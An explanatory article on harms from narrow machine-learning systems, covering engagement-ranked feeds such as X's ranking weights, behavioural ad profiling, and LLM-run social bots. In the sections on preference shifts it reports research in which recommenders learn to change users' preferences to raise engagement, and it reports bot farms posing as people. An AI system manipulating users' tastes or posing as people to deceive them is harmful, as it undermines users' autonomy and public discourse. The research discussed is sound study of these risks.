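# Harms from narrow machine-learning systems: engagement-driven feeds, behavioural profiling and misinformation bots

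## What are narrow machine-learning systems, and how can they harm people?

A narrow machine-learning system is trained for one kind of task, such as predicting clicks, and has no general abilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give web search ranking and chess as examples. They contrast narrow AI with general-purpose AI, which can perform many different tasks and underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), did not cover narrow AI but acknowledged that it can be "highly relevant from a risk and safety perspective".

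Narrow systems operated on a large scale long before chatbots did. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, traces the first widely known online recommender to Amazon in the late 1990s. By 2020, Amazon attributed 35% of its purchases to recommendations and YouTube attributed 70% of its views to them, according to *Online targeting* (2020), a review by the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Critics have complained for years about feeds that use such systems to order videos and posts by expected reaction. They have also objected to models that profile people from their behaviour and to automated accounts that pose as people.

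### Training, objectives and proxies

Engineers train such a model on past examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Each example pairs circumstances with an outcome, such as a viewer's history and the video they were shown with whether they clicked. The model starts with arbitrary internal numbers, called weights, and produces a prediction, say a 20% chance of a click. A training procedure compares the prediction with what happened and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A common measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If the viewer clicked, a prediction of 20% has an error of 1.61, and a prediction of 80% has an error of 0.22. After enough rounds, the model makes useful predictions about viewers and videos that were not in the examples.

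A model can predict which films people will like without being told what the films are about. In 2006 Netflix released 100 million film ratings by half a million users and offered a million dollars for the best predictions. According to Narayanan, the winning approach gave every user and every film a short list of numbers, then predicted each rating by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. If the first entry stands for "funny" and the second for "informative", a user with the numbers (1, 0) cares only about humour and a film with (1, 1) is both funny and informative, so the prediction is 1×1 + 0×1 = 1. In practice nobody labels the entries. Training finds the numbers that best reproduce the old ratings, and something like genre emerges from them.

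A system's objective is the quantity that engineers train or tune it to make as large as possible. The click model's own objective is accuracy. The deployer (the organisation or person who puts the system to use and can change or withdraw it) then attaches an action to the predictions, such as putting the item most likely to be clicked at the top, and the whole system's only objective becomes clicks. Narayanan gives the example of an advertisement that shows earwax or toenail fungus. The system does not measure how many viewers are disgusted. So few people click on any advertisement that this one counts as a success if one viewer in a thousand clicks on it out of morbid curiosity.

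Companies also care about other things, including whether users come back next year. But when a company chooses a post to show someone, it can't measure how that choice will affect whether the person comes back. It can measure engagement, meaning reactions such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares, immediately and in bulk. Engagement therefore serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what the company really wants. Proxies can fail. Until 2012, for example, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and misleading or sexualised thumbnails spread across the site. YouTube then switched to watch time, which is a better but still indirect measure of interest.

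Bengio and colleagues call the general problem goal misspecification, in which the specified objective imperfectly represents what the developer intended. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, separates three things that engagement data do not distinguish: what people do, what they want and what they value. Researchers have often treated what people do as a measure of what they want. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), the dominant way of evaluating recommenders treats behaviour as the truth about satisfaction. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) is more careful. It estimates the amount of viewing that Netflix's recommendations generate but makes no precise claims about whether viewers are better off.

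### A video feed, an advertising profile, a network of fake accounts

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by a ranking score that combines several predicted reactions. On TikTok, for example, a teenager sees one video at a time, full screen. If she lets a cooking clip play to the end, swipes past a news item after two seconds and watches a dance twice, the app records all three reactions, even though she has pressed no button to express an opinion. Narayanan calculates that an hour a day for four years, at 20 seconds a video with half of them skipped, leaves more than half a million records for a single person. To pick the next video, the software estimates her reaction from the way people with similar records reacted to similar videos. Its individual guesses are poor. Users engage with under 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a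 little over 5% on TikTok. But applied to millions of people, a slight improvement in prediction determines which videos find an audience.

When a man opens a news site to check the football scores, the publisher auctions the advertising space beside the article as the page loads. Trackers supply the bidders with details about him, and some bidders look up more in the files of data brokers, companies that gather and resell personal data. Academics cited in *Online targeting* estimated that, through this trade, more than 50 advertising-technology firms observe at least 91% of an average user's browsing history. Some of the bidders' information is fact, and some comes from profiling, the automated inference of a person's traits, state or likely behaviour from data about them. An advertiser can also give Facebook a list of its customers and ask for the 1% of users who most resemble them.

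Who sees an advertisement, and how often, depends on the objective the advertiser picks. If the advertiser asks for sales, a small number of promising customers may see the same advertisement repeatedly. If it asks for reach, many more people see it, less often.

In the third scene, several people who appear to be Americans agree with one another in the replies to a political post. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced a search of 968 X accounts that belonged to what it called a bot farm. The department said that Russia's state-run news network RT had developed the software and that Russia's Federal Security Service operated it. The profiles were fictitious, and many purported to belong to people in the United States. Accounts like these are social bots, which are run wholly or partly by software but presented as people. They are often part of an influence operation, a coordinated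 and deceptive effort to shape public opinion, in which people may also write and post.

Many older bots used no machine learning. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) describes them as following predefined scripts and fixed rules. They posted at high rates and relied on hashtags and stock replies, which made them fairly easy to spot. Many bots now run on large language models, which are general-purpose systems that can also do unrelated tasks, such as summarising a contract. These bots still count as narrow systems because the operator gives the model one narrow job.

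Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, set up such a job to study it. They had a language model write a short description of a real Reddit or Telegram user from up to ten of that person's past conversations. In one version they also retrieved the five earlier threads most like the current one. They then gave this material to a second model and told it to reply in the user's manner at the exact point where the user had replied. The model needs no political aims to do this, and no understanding of what the replies are for.

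Real operators assign similar tasks. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably of Chinese origin, whose users wrote instructions in Chinese asking for posts in the voices of various Americans criticising data centres. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) adds that the same users wanted code to automate logins and help with extracting usernames. Even on Moltbook, a network meant for AI agents, *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that four accounts had produced 32.4% of the site's 405,707 comments, often within seconds of one another, and traced all four to a single human controller.

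### Kinds of harm, and what the operator knew

A user is harmed when they lose time, money, health or fair treatment because of a system. They may spend an evening on it that they later regret, send savings to a fraudulent advertiser, suffer a worsening eating disorder, or never see a job advertisement because of their sex. Harm to public discourse is damage to the ways people argue and decide things together. It includes false beliefs, hostility between groups, and faked consensus, in which a few operators pose as many people. Misinformation is false or misleading content, and it is called disinformation when someone spreads it with intent to deceive.

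Harm to public discourse includes more than harm to users. Narayanan points out that people who consume election misinformation may love it, so their satisfaction doesn't show how it affects everyone else. A plausible mechanism also doesn't prove that damage occurred. *Online targeting* described the evidence on several of these harms as contested, and Lerman, who blames engagement ranking for much of the trouble, concedes that the causal effect of social media on mental health is still disputed.

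The harms also differ in how they stand to the operator's intentions and knowledge.

- **Intended harm.** The Russian bot farm existed to deceive. Intent does not guarantee success, however: PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* reported that the data-centre campaign "achieved basically nothing".
- **Unforeseen side effect.** Some Black Netflix users complained that the service chose thumbnails for them by race, for example by picturing two minor characters who were Black. Netflix replied that it never asks for race. Narayanan sees no contradiction, since a model that personalises by viewing history can reconstruct something close to race without anyone intending it.
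- **Side effect known to the operator and left in place.** Facebook surveyed users about which posts were "bad for the world" and found that posts with wide reach were more likely to fall into that class. Its first model for demoting them worked, but people opened the app less often. The company deployed a weaker version.

The Facebook case is a partial one, because the company addressed some of the problem but left the part that was expensive to remove. A case can also move from one class to another. If Netflix had confirmed the pattern in its thumbnails and kept the design, an unforeseen effect would have become a known one, with no change to the software. Classifying a case therefore requires evidence of what people inside the company knew and when, not just measurements of damage. This is why leaked documents and court records are so important here.

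The larger underlying claim is that these harms result from the choices people make when they train and deploy the systems, such as which objective to set, which proxy to accept for it, and what to leave running after warnings of harm. The main competing explanations are that feeds give users what they demand, that any company that held back would lose out to competitors, or that nobody can foresee the effects of systems this large.

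### Experiments, audits and effect sizes

The simplest way to look for harm is to compare heavy users with light ones, but the results are easy to misinterpret. If teenagers who spend five hours a day on a feed are unhappier than those who spend one, the feed may have made them unhappy, unhappy teenagers may turn to the feed, or trouble at home may cause both the unhappiness and the heavy use.

A randomised field experiment deals with this by randomly assigning real users, in their ordinary surroundings, to a treatment group whose feed changes or a control group whose feed stays the same. Because assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be similar, so a later difference between them larger than chance would produce is the effect of the change. Platforms constantly run such trials, called A/B tests, but Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues note in *A survey on the impact of AI-based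 recommenders on human behaviours* (2024) that outsiders have little access to the results.

The method assumes that treating one person doesn't affect the others, but on a social network people in the control group read, answer and copy people in the treatment group. If a ranking change coarsens political debate for everybody, both groups are affected and comparing them does not reveal the harm. A trial of a few weeks can also miss long-term effects. Facebook found, for example, that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

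An audit examines a system from the outside. Auditors might create test accounts that differ in one respect, such as stated age, and record what the platform shows each one. They might also collect volunteers' real feeds and compare them with a chronological feed, which lists posts from followed accounts newest first rather than by predicted engagement. Audits provide good evidence of what a system shows people, but much weaker evidence of how it affects them.

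To compare results across studies, researchers usually express them in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people differ on a scale. Researchers calculate it by squaring each person's distance from the average, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Suppose people rate their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20. If the treatment group averages 52 and the control group 50, the effect is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1 standard deviations. On a bell-shaped distribution, an effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the control group to about its 54th percentile, and an effect of 0.5 would move them to about the 69th.

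Estimates also come with a margin of error, usually given as a 95% confidence interval. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. An estimate of 0.1 with an interval from −0.05 to 0.25 is compatible with no effect, but also with an effect more than twice as large as the estimate. A study that "finds no effect" may have been too small to detect one.

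An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is hard to notice in any one person but can matter across a population. Suppose that people need treatment if their distress is more than two standard deviations above the average, which is true of about 2.3% of them. If a feed raised everyone's distress by 0.1 standard deviations, that share would rise to 2.9%. On a platform with 100 million users, about 600,000 more people would need treatment.

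## How does a feed choose what to show, and how can that work against the user?

Outsiders usually have to work out how a platform orders its feed from leaks, audits and experiments. X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its For You feed and has disclosed more than any other large social network. Its January 2026 release left out too much to be of real use, according to the researchers in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). On 13 August X added the weights it gives each kind of reaction, its filters and the code that trains its model. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which relays a TechCrunch report, puts the codebase at 10 to 15 times its former size. X still does not release its users' data, and nobody outside the company can confirm that the published code is exactly what runs on its servers.

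### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

When a user opens the feed, the software first gathers candidate posts from two main sources, according to the description X (2026) published with the code. A component named Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another, Phoenix, searches the rest of the site. Phoenix turns the user's history into a list of numbers, holds a similar list for each of millions of posts, and uses the same arithmetic as in the Netflix contest to find the best matches. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

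A second part of Phoenix predicts how the user will react to each of the few thousand posts that remain. It is a transformer, the type of neural network that underlies chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model from the AI company xAI. It takes the sequence of posts the user has liked, replied to, shared and so on, and outputs probabilities, such as a 5% chance that this user will like this post and a 0.2% chance that they will reply. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walkthrough of the August code, counts about sixty predictions per post, including the number of seconds the user will spend looking at it. X says it has eliminated every hand-engineered feature from the system, meaning that its engineers don't tell the model which topics or tones to favour.

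The software then combines the predictions into a ranking score:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of the reaction)

Training sets the probabilities, but X's staff set the weights, which are plain numbers in a configuration file. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for a Russian security news site, lists the values in the August release. The main ones are these:

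| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to the post | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The formula multiplies the weight for a report, 234, by the predicted chance that this particular viewer will report the post. It doesn't count reports that other people have made. People soon divided 234 by the 0.5 weight for a like and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a note to the code the next day to correct this. On average, the predicted chance of a report is more than a thousand times smaller than that of a like. Suppose the model predicts a 5% chance of a like and a 0.005% chance of a report. The like then adds 0.025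 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012. If the weight for a report were near 1, the report would make no practical difference.

### One number, two feeds

A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on a weight. Post A is a photograph of a garden, and post B is an insult. For one user, the model predicts a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply to A. For B, it predicts 5% for a like and 4% for a reply, because angry people tend to answer back.

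If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, A scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and B scores 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09, so the garden comes first. If staff raise the reply weight to 10, A scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and B scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45, so the insult comes first. The two scores are equal when 0.10 + 0.01w = 0.05 + 0.04w, where w is the reply weight. This gives w = 0.05 ÷ 0.03, or about 1.67, and the insult comes first at any higher weight. Staff changed only the reply weight, while the user, the posts and the predictions stayed the same.

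In X's August formula a reply also weighs ten times as much as a like. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that, according to comments in the code, the weights partly compensate for how rare each action is, so X's staff may not value replies ten times as highly as likes. If the average post had a 5% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, weights of 0.5 and 5 would make the two reactions count equally. But making them count equally is still a decision, and it favours posts that are unusually likely to get a reply, for whatever reason.

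The other terms in X's formula could reverse the result. At the August weights, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.225, a lead of 0.125 for the insult. That lead would disappear if the predicted chance of the user pressing "not interested" were 0.29 percentage points higher for B than for A. The result therefore depends a good deal on whether people who dislike an insult press that button or type an angry answer. X's staff have also added a bonus for original posts by people who follow the user and are followed back, which raises the reply weight from 5 to 20. If A came from such a person and B didn't, A would score 0.25 and return to first place.

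Platforms tend to adjust these weights frequently, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, which discusses the company's first release in 2023. In that release, a reply weighed 27 times as much as a like. More recently, X's penalty for "not interested" rose from 43.2 in August to 47.52 in late September, 52.272 in mid-October, 53.07 in early November and 55.72 in December, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's commentary on the latest release. The first two increases are exactly 10%, as one would expect if a member of staff were adjusting a setting. Mick also puts the weight of a like at 0.708, up from 0.5. X separately changed how it orders replies in July, when it began to favour those from accounts the reader follows, as Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people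 you already follow*.

After calculating the sum, the software applies some final rules. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, but this share never falls below 25%. Posts by accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. One new post by a little-known author may move up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. The software also spreads out posts that resemble one another. It then selects 50 posts, removes those that break its visibility rules and shows about 35. The visibility rules are stricter for accounts the user doesn't follow, and they might well stop post B. Mick reports that once X has labelled a post as an insult aimed at people, it can't reach the For You feeds of non-followers.

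The user's reactions to those 35 posts then become examples for training the next version of the model.

### Why engagement is a poor proxy

A like or a reply is only a proxy for what a user gets out of a post, and proxies tend to become less reliable once they are used as targets. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical relationships in monetary policy tended to break down once the authorities relied on them for control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

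Selection alone can make a feed work against the user, even when its proxy for what the user values is usually accurate. Suppose the proxy is the chance of a reply, and the feed has 1,000 candidate posts for 50 places. For 950 of them, the chance of a reply runs from 0 to 2% and rises exactly in line with how much the user would value the post. The other 50 are insults, which the user doesn't value at all, and each has a 4% chance of a reply. In a random sample of posts, the proxy would be accurate about 19 times in 20. But a feed that ranked posts by this proxy would fill all 50 places with insults, because ranking selects the posts with the highest scores, and here those are the posts for which the proxy fails.

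A company might argue that nobody forces people to keep scrolling, so those who stay must want what they are getting. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference because it treats people's behaviour as evidence of what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, examines this reasoning using a model of a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only their engagement.

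In the model, each user consists of two decision-makers. The impulsive one reacts to whatever is on the screen without considering what follows. The reflective one thinks ahead, weighs the time each item takes, and decides whether to open the app, knowing how the impulsive one will behave once it is open. Welfare is the value of the session to the reflective decision-maker.

A simple version needs four quantities. Each worthwhile item has a value v, and every item, worthwhile or not, costs W in time. After each worthwhile item there is a probability q that the next one will be worthwhile too. Once the user has had enough, the reflective side would like to stop, but there is a probability p, each time, that impulse carries the user on to another item. On average the user watches 1/(1 − q) worthwhile items and then p/(1 − p) more out of impulse. Welfare is the value of the worthwhile items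 minus the cost of all of them:

welfare = v/(1 − q) − W × [1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)]

With v = 3 and W = 1, illustrative numbers work out as follows:

| Feed | q | p | Items watched | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Worthwhile for longer | 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 15 |

Both changes to the original feed raise engagement by half, from six items to nine, but one makes the user worse off and the other much better off. A platform that records only the number of items watched can't tell the two changes apart, and they would score equally in an A/B test on that measure. The paper's main result is that whether more engagement means more welfare depends on which property of the content has changed, which a platform can't determine from engagement data alone.

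In the model, engagement keeps rising as the platform raises p, and it is highest just before the user quits. At p = 0.9, the user watches 14 items, but the session is worth only 1. At about p = 0.91, the session is worth nothing, and the reflective side stops opening the app.

Some of this depends on debatable assumptions. The model measures welfare by the reflective side's judgement, but someone who enjoys an idle hour of silly videos may have lost nothing. Another assumption is that users predict their own impulses correctly. If they underestimate them, as people often do, they will keep opening an app that leaves them worse off, and no sudden departure will warn the platform. Because the model is theoretical, it can't establish whether any actual feed resembles the second or third row of the table.

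A company doesn't have to be greedy for its feed to harm users, because a benevolent company that trusted engagement data would make the same mistakes. But the company still chooses to trust those data. It could, for instance, ask people what they think of their feeds, and X's code already reserves position 12 in the feed for an occasional survey.

In October 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, said the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). That might help with posts that attract clicks and then disappoint, but it wouldn't help with the problem that Kleinberg and his co-authors describe, because a person who can't put the phone down also has a long viewing time.

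### Learning from data that the feed has shaped

The feed affects both the user's tastes and the supply of posts, which we have treated as fixed so far. The model then trains on the results.

A feed's choices affect its own training data, because users can react only to what it shows them. If the model underrates a new author, few people see and react to that author's posts, so the next round of training has little evidence to correct the mistake. A post near the top, by contrast, gets reactions partly because of its position. X's boost for little-known authors partly corrects this by showing people some posts that the formula would have ranked low, which produces evidence about them.

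Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt studied this kind of loop in a 2018 simulation, in which they repeatedly retrained recommenders on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced. The simulated users' behaviour became more alike than it needed to be, and the users were no better off. Researchers can measure the loss exactly in a simulation because they know what every user likes, but the size of the effect is much harder to establish on a live platform, where nobody has that information.

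Creators also adapt to the ranking, and the evidence for this comes from real platforms. The Knight First Amendment Institute's article on the 2023 release warned that people could use the published formula to game the ranking. After the August 2026 release, Social Media Today advised its readers that the best way to increase a post's reach on X was to get people to copy and share its link. Publishers had adapted similarly after Facebook gave more weight to comments in 2018. These cases differ from the earlier example of Goodhart's law, in which the insults were already in the pool, because people write new posts to suit the measure. As a result, a proxy that worked when staff chose it gets worse with use.

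According to Mick, X added labels on 19 November for posts that push people to reply, share or click, but left them switched off at first. X says its ranking leaves predicted replies out of the score of any post with the reply label. In the December release, the software began looking up the labels for the top 200 candidates each time it builds a feed. Mick couldn't confirm that posts with the reply label actually lose the points, because one last switch isn't in the public code. Since X created the labels, it must have known by mid-November at the latest that its feed had the side effect of encouraging people to fish for replies, and it had at least begun to address the problem.

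### Can a recommender gain by changing what people want?

The most contested of these loops involves the user's own preferences. Whether changing them would help a system meet its objective depends on the objective's horizon, meaning how far into the future it extends.

Suppose a user clicks on 30% of cooking posts and 20% of political ones. Each political post makes the user slightly more interested in politics and raises the chance of a click on the next one by one percentage point, up to a limit of 50%. A system that maximises the chance of a click on the very next post will always show cooking. Over ten posts, cooking still gets more expected clicks, 3 compared with about 2.5. But over a hundred posts, cooking gets 30 and politics about 45, so a system whose objective covers all hundred will do better by showing politics and accepting fewer clicks at first. The system can learn to do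 this without any concept of persuasion, as long as training favours whichever sequence of posts earned more clicks.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought this idea to a wide audience in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that an algorithm that maximises clicks can succeed by making people more predictable as well as by learning what they like. He suggested that such an algorithm would tend to push users towards political extremes, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. The reasoning is logical, but it depends on two empirical assumptions. Deployed systems would have to optimise far enough ahead for changing users to increase clicks, and people with extreme views would have to click more predictably.

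*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, 2020) showed that training a system to pursue only immediate reward, an obvious safeguard, may not be enough. In one test, software agents repeatedly chose between an action with a larger immediate reward and one with a smaller immediate reward that increased the reward in the next round. The researchers trained the agents to maximise only the immediate reward, so they should always have chosen the first action. But when the researchers added an outer loop that compared several agents from time to time and replaced the weaker ones with copies of the stronger, many agents learned to choose the second. Each comparison covered several rounds, so agents that had increased their own future rewards tended to win.

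The same researchers also built a toy news recommender with simulated readers. With a strong outer loop, the recommenders improved their results partly by changing their readers. The same can happen at real companies, because A/B testing is also an outer loop. If staff run several versions of a ranking system for a month and keep the one with the most engagement, they select for whatever raised engagement over that month, including any change in users, even if every model predicts only the next click. The engineers needn't have intended or noticed this, although published research has described the effect since 2020.

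In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll, Russell and colleagues proposed a way to predict how a recommender would change users' preferences before it goes live. They trained a model on records of users' past behaviour to estimate how preferences change in response to what people see. They then compared the changes it predicted for a new recommender with a set of "safe shifts", such as those that would have happened without the recommender's interference, and penalised the recommender for straying too far from them. In their simulations, recommenders that optimised for long-term engagement moved users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. The penalty prevented this, and the recommenders still generated engagement.

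It is difficult to decide which shifts in users' tastes are safe, and Carroll and colleagues leave that judgement to the system's designers. People's tastes change all the time, often for the better, and someone who discovers jazz through a recommendation hasn't obviously been manipulated. There is also no neutral feed to compare with, since even a chronological one favours whoever posts most often.

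These preference-shift results all come from simulations in which the researchers wrote the rules for how users change. They show that the incentive exists under those rules and that ordinary training methods can find it. Real users' preferences may be much harder to shift, or may shift in directions that don't help the system.

There is less evidence from real platforms. X's published formula scores a post by the user's likely reactions to it. It doesn't estimate what the user will want next month, although it does count a predicted follow, and follows affect later feeds. Other companies have optimised over longer periods. Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google reported in 2019 that YouTube was running a recommender trained by reinforcement learning, a method that can credit a recommendation with later rewards as well as immediate ones. They measured viewing but not whether viewers' preferences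 had changed.

A feed can change its users. In a randomised experiment on X, summarised by Nature Asia (2026), the ranked feed shifted people's political attitudes, and the effect persisted after the ranking ended. The experiment doesn't show that this shift increased engagement, or that training had favoured it for that reason. A proper test would randomly assign real users to a short-horizon or a long-horizon version of the same recommender, and would measure what they wanted before and after by some means other than their clicks. The large platforms have everything they need to run such a test, but none appears to have published one.

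## Do engagement-ranked feeds show people what they want, and do they change political views?

The most direct way to find out whether people want what an engagement-ranked feed shows them is to ask them. Researchers call the answers stated preferences, as opposed to revealed preferences. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked 806 American Twitter users this question in February 2023, before the site became X.

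A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each participant. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, about twenty each, in a random order. Earlier studies had found that angry tweets attract more engagement, but they couldn't separate the effect of the ranking from people's choice to follow angry accounts. Comparing two feeds for the same person largely removes that problem.

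The table gives the average difference between the ranked and the chronological tweets, in standard deviations of the participants' ratings.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). The researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, judge the tweets themselves, with similar results.

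Overall, people wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, and the ranked tweets made them happier as well as angrier. But they wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's, even though Twitter's own trials had shown that the ranked feed makes people spend more time on the site. This is the kind of gap between engagement and welfare that Kleinberg and his co-authors described in theory.

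When Milli and her co-authors re-ranked each person's twenty tweets by the person's own answers about what they wanted to see, the top ten were calmer and less partisan, mostly because tweets from the other party and attacks on the reader's own party had dropped out. Attacks on the other party remained about as common as before. Economists often distrust stated preferences because people may give the answer that sounds respectable, but these answers weren't especially high-minded. A feed that followed people's stated wishes might be more pleasant and more one-sided, although twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement, are too small a pool to settle that.

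The participants were younger than Twitter users in general, and more of them were Democrats (56%, against 43% in a national survey from 2020). They had to consider every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past most of them. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, since people follow accounts that the ranked feed has introduced to them. The comparison may therefore understate the effect of ranking over several years.

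### Replies to posts that people dislike

People's values may also differ from what they say they want to see. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the feeds of 715 American X users with the users' values. The users filled in a standard psychological survey covering 19 values, such as tolerance, dominance and hedonism. An extension collected their For You and Following feeds in September and October 2024, and the researchers scored the posts for the same values.

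The accounts people followed mostly reflected their values, as did most of what they liked and reposted. But the values in the posts that the algorithm tended to amplify correlated negatively with users' own values, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). In an article republished by Stuff, three of the researchers report that the algorithm was most likely to promote posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe. It was most likely to demote posts about looking after people, being dependable and protecting nature.

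The researchers attribute the mismatch to replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions, but people often replied to posts that clashed with their values, and the algorithm appeared to give more weight to replies than to likes. This is consistent with Twitter's 2023 code, which weighted replies heavily.

This explanation is plausible, but the study was observational, and the researchers didn't test the effect of changing the weight of replies. A simpler possible explanation is that X promoted posts about tradition and order to everybody, perhaps because the site had more right-wing content. People who care most about nature or distant strangers would then see a mismatch even if they never replied to anything. That could partly explain why the amplified content was more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. Epstein told 404 Media that he didn't yet know the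 reason for that difference. A clash of values also doesn't prove that a post was unwelcome, because some people like to know what their opponents are saying.

The best support for the explanation came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who responded that the prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to get a reaction. He wrote that "we were aware" that angry replies led to more of it. He said X had since given extra weight to replies to friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The extra weight is probably the bonus for mutual followers in the published code. X hasn't released data to check the size of the improvement, and Bier didn't say how long the company had known about the problem before it acted. By his account, ragebait was a known side effect of a weight that X's staff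 had set and could change.

### Removing the ranking on Facebook and Instagram

A tweet that makes someone angry may not have a lasting effect on their political views. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues tested for lasting effects in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), with more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group received a chronological feed and the rest kept the ranked one. The academics worked with staff at Meta, which owns both platforms. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), their agreement allowed Meta to reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and Meta could not censor findings.

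Users of the ranked feeds spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average American user, and those on the chronological feeds spent 37% more. Removing the ranking therefore cut their time by about a fifth. It also changed what they saw on Facebook:

| Type of content | Average share of Facebook feeds | Change with a chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% |
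| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% |

The researchers found no significant effect on participants' political knowledge, disagreement about issues or affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other. The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) puts the margin of error for affective polarisation at about 0.03 standard deviations either way, after an average of six weeks' treatment. The experiment therefore ruled out all but a very small effect of this change over this period.

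However, the chronological feed had several effects that may have offset one another. People saw less incivility and spent less time on Facebook, either of which might calm them, but a larger share of what they saw was political or came from untrustworthy sources. A companion experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, which reduced content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. That didn't significantly affect polarisation either, although people knew less about the news.

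The main dispute is about the feed the control group saw. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranked feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that the original paper didn't report them. Using a separate Facebook dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. Some readers had taken the experiment as evidence that algorithms do little to expose people to bad information. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) lists the belief that algorithms are largely responsible for such exposure as one of three common misperceptions.

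The emergency measures might account for almost half of the difference in untrustworthy content between the ranked and chronological feeds. In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was about 41% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or 0.59 times as large. If the measures reduced the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout, it would have been 0.59 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78 times as large without them, which is 22% lower. Facebook's ordinary ranking would then still have shown less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed. This estimate is rough, because the two datasets define "untrustworthy" differently and most of the measures have no public start or end dates.

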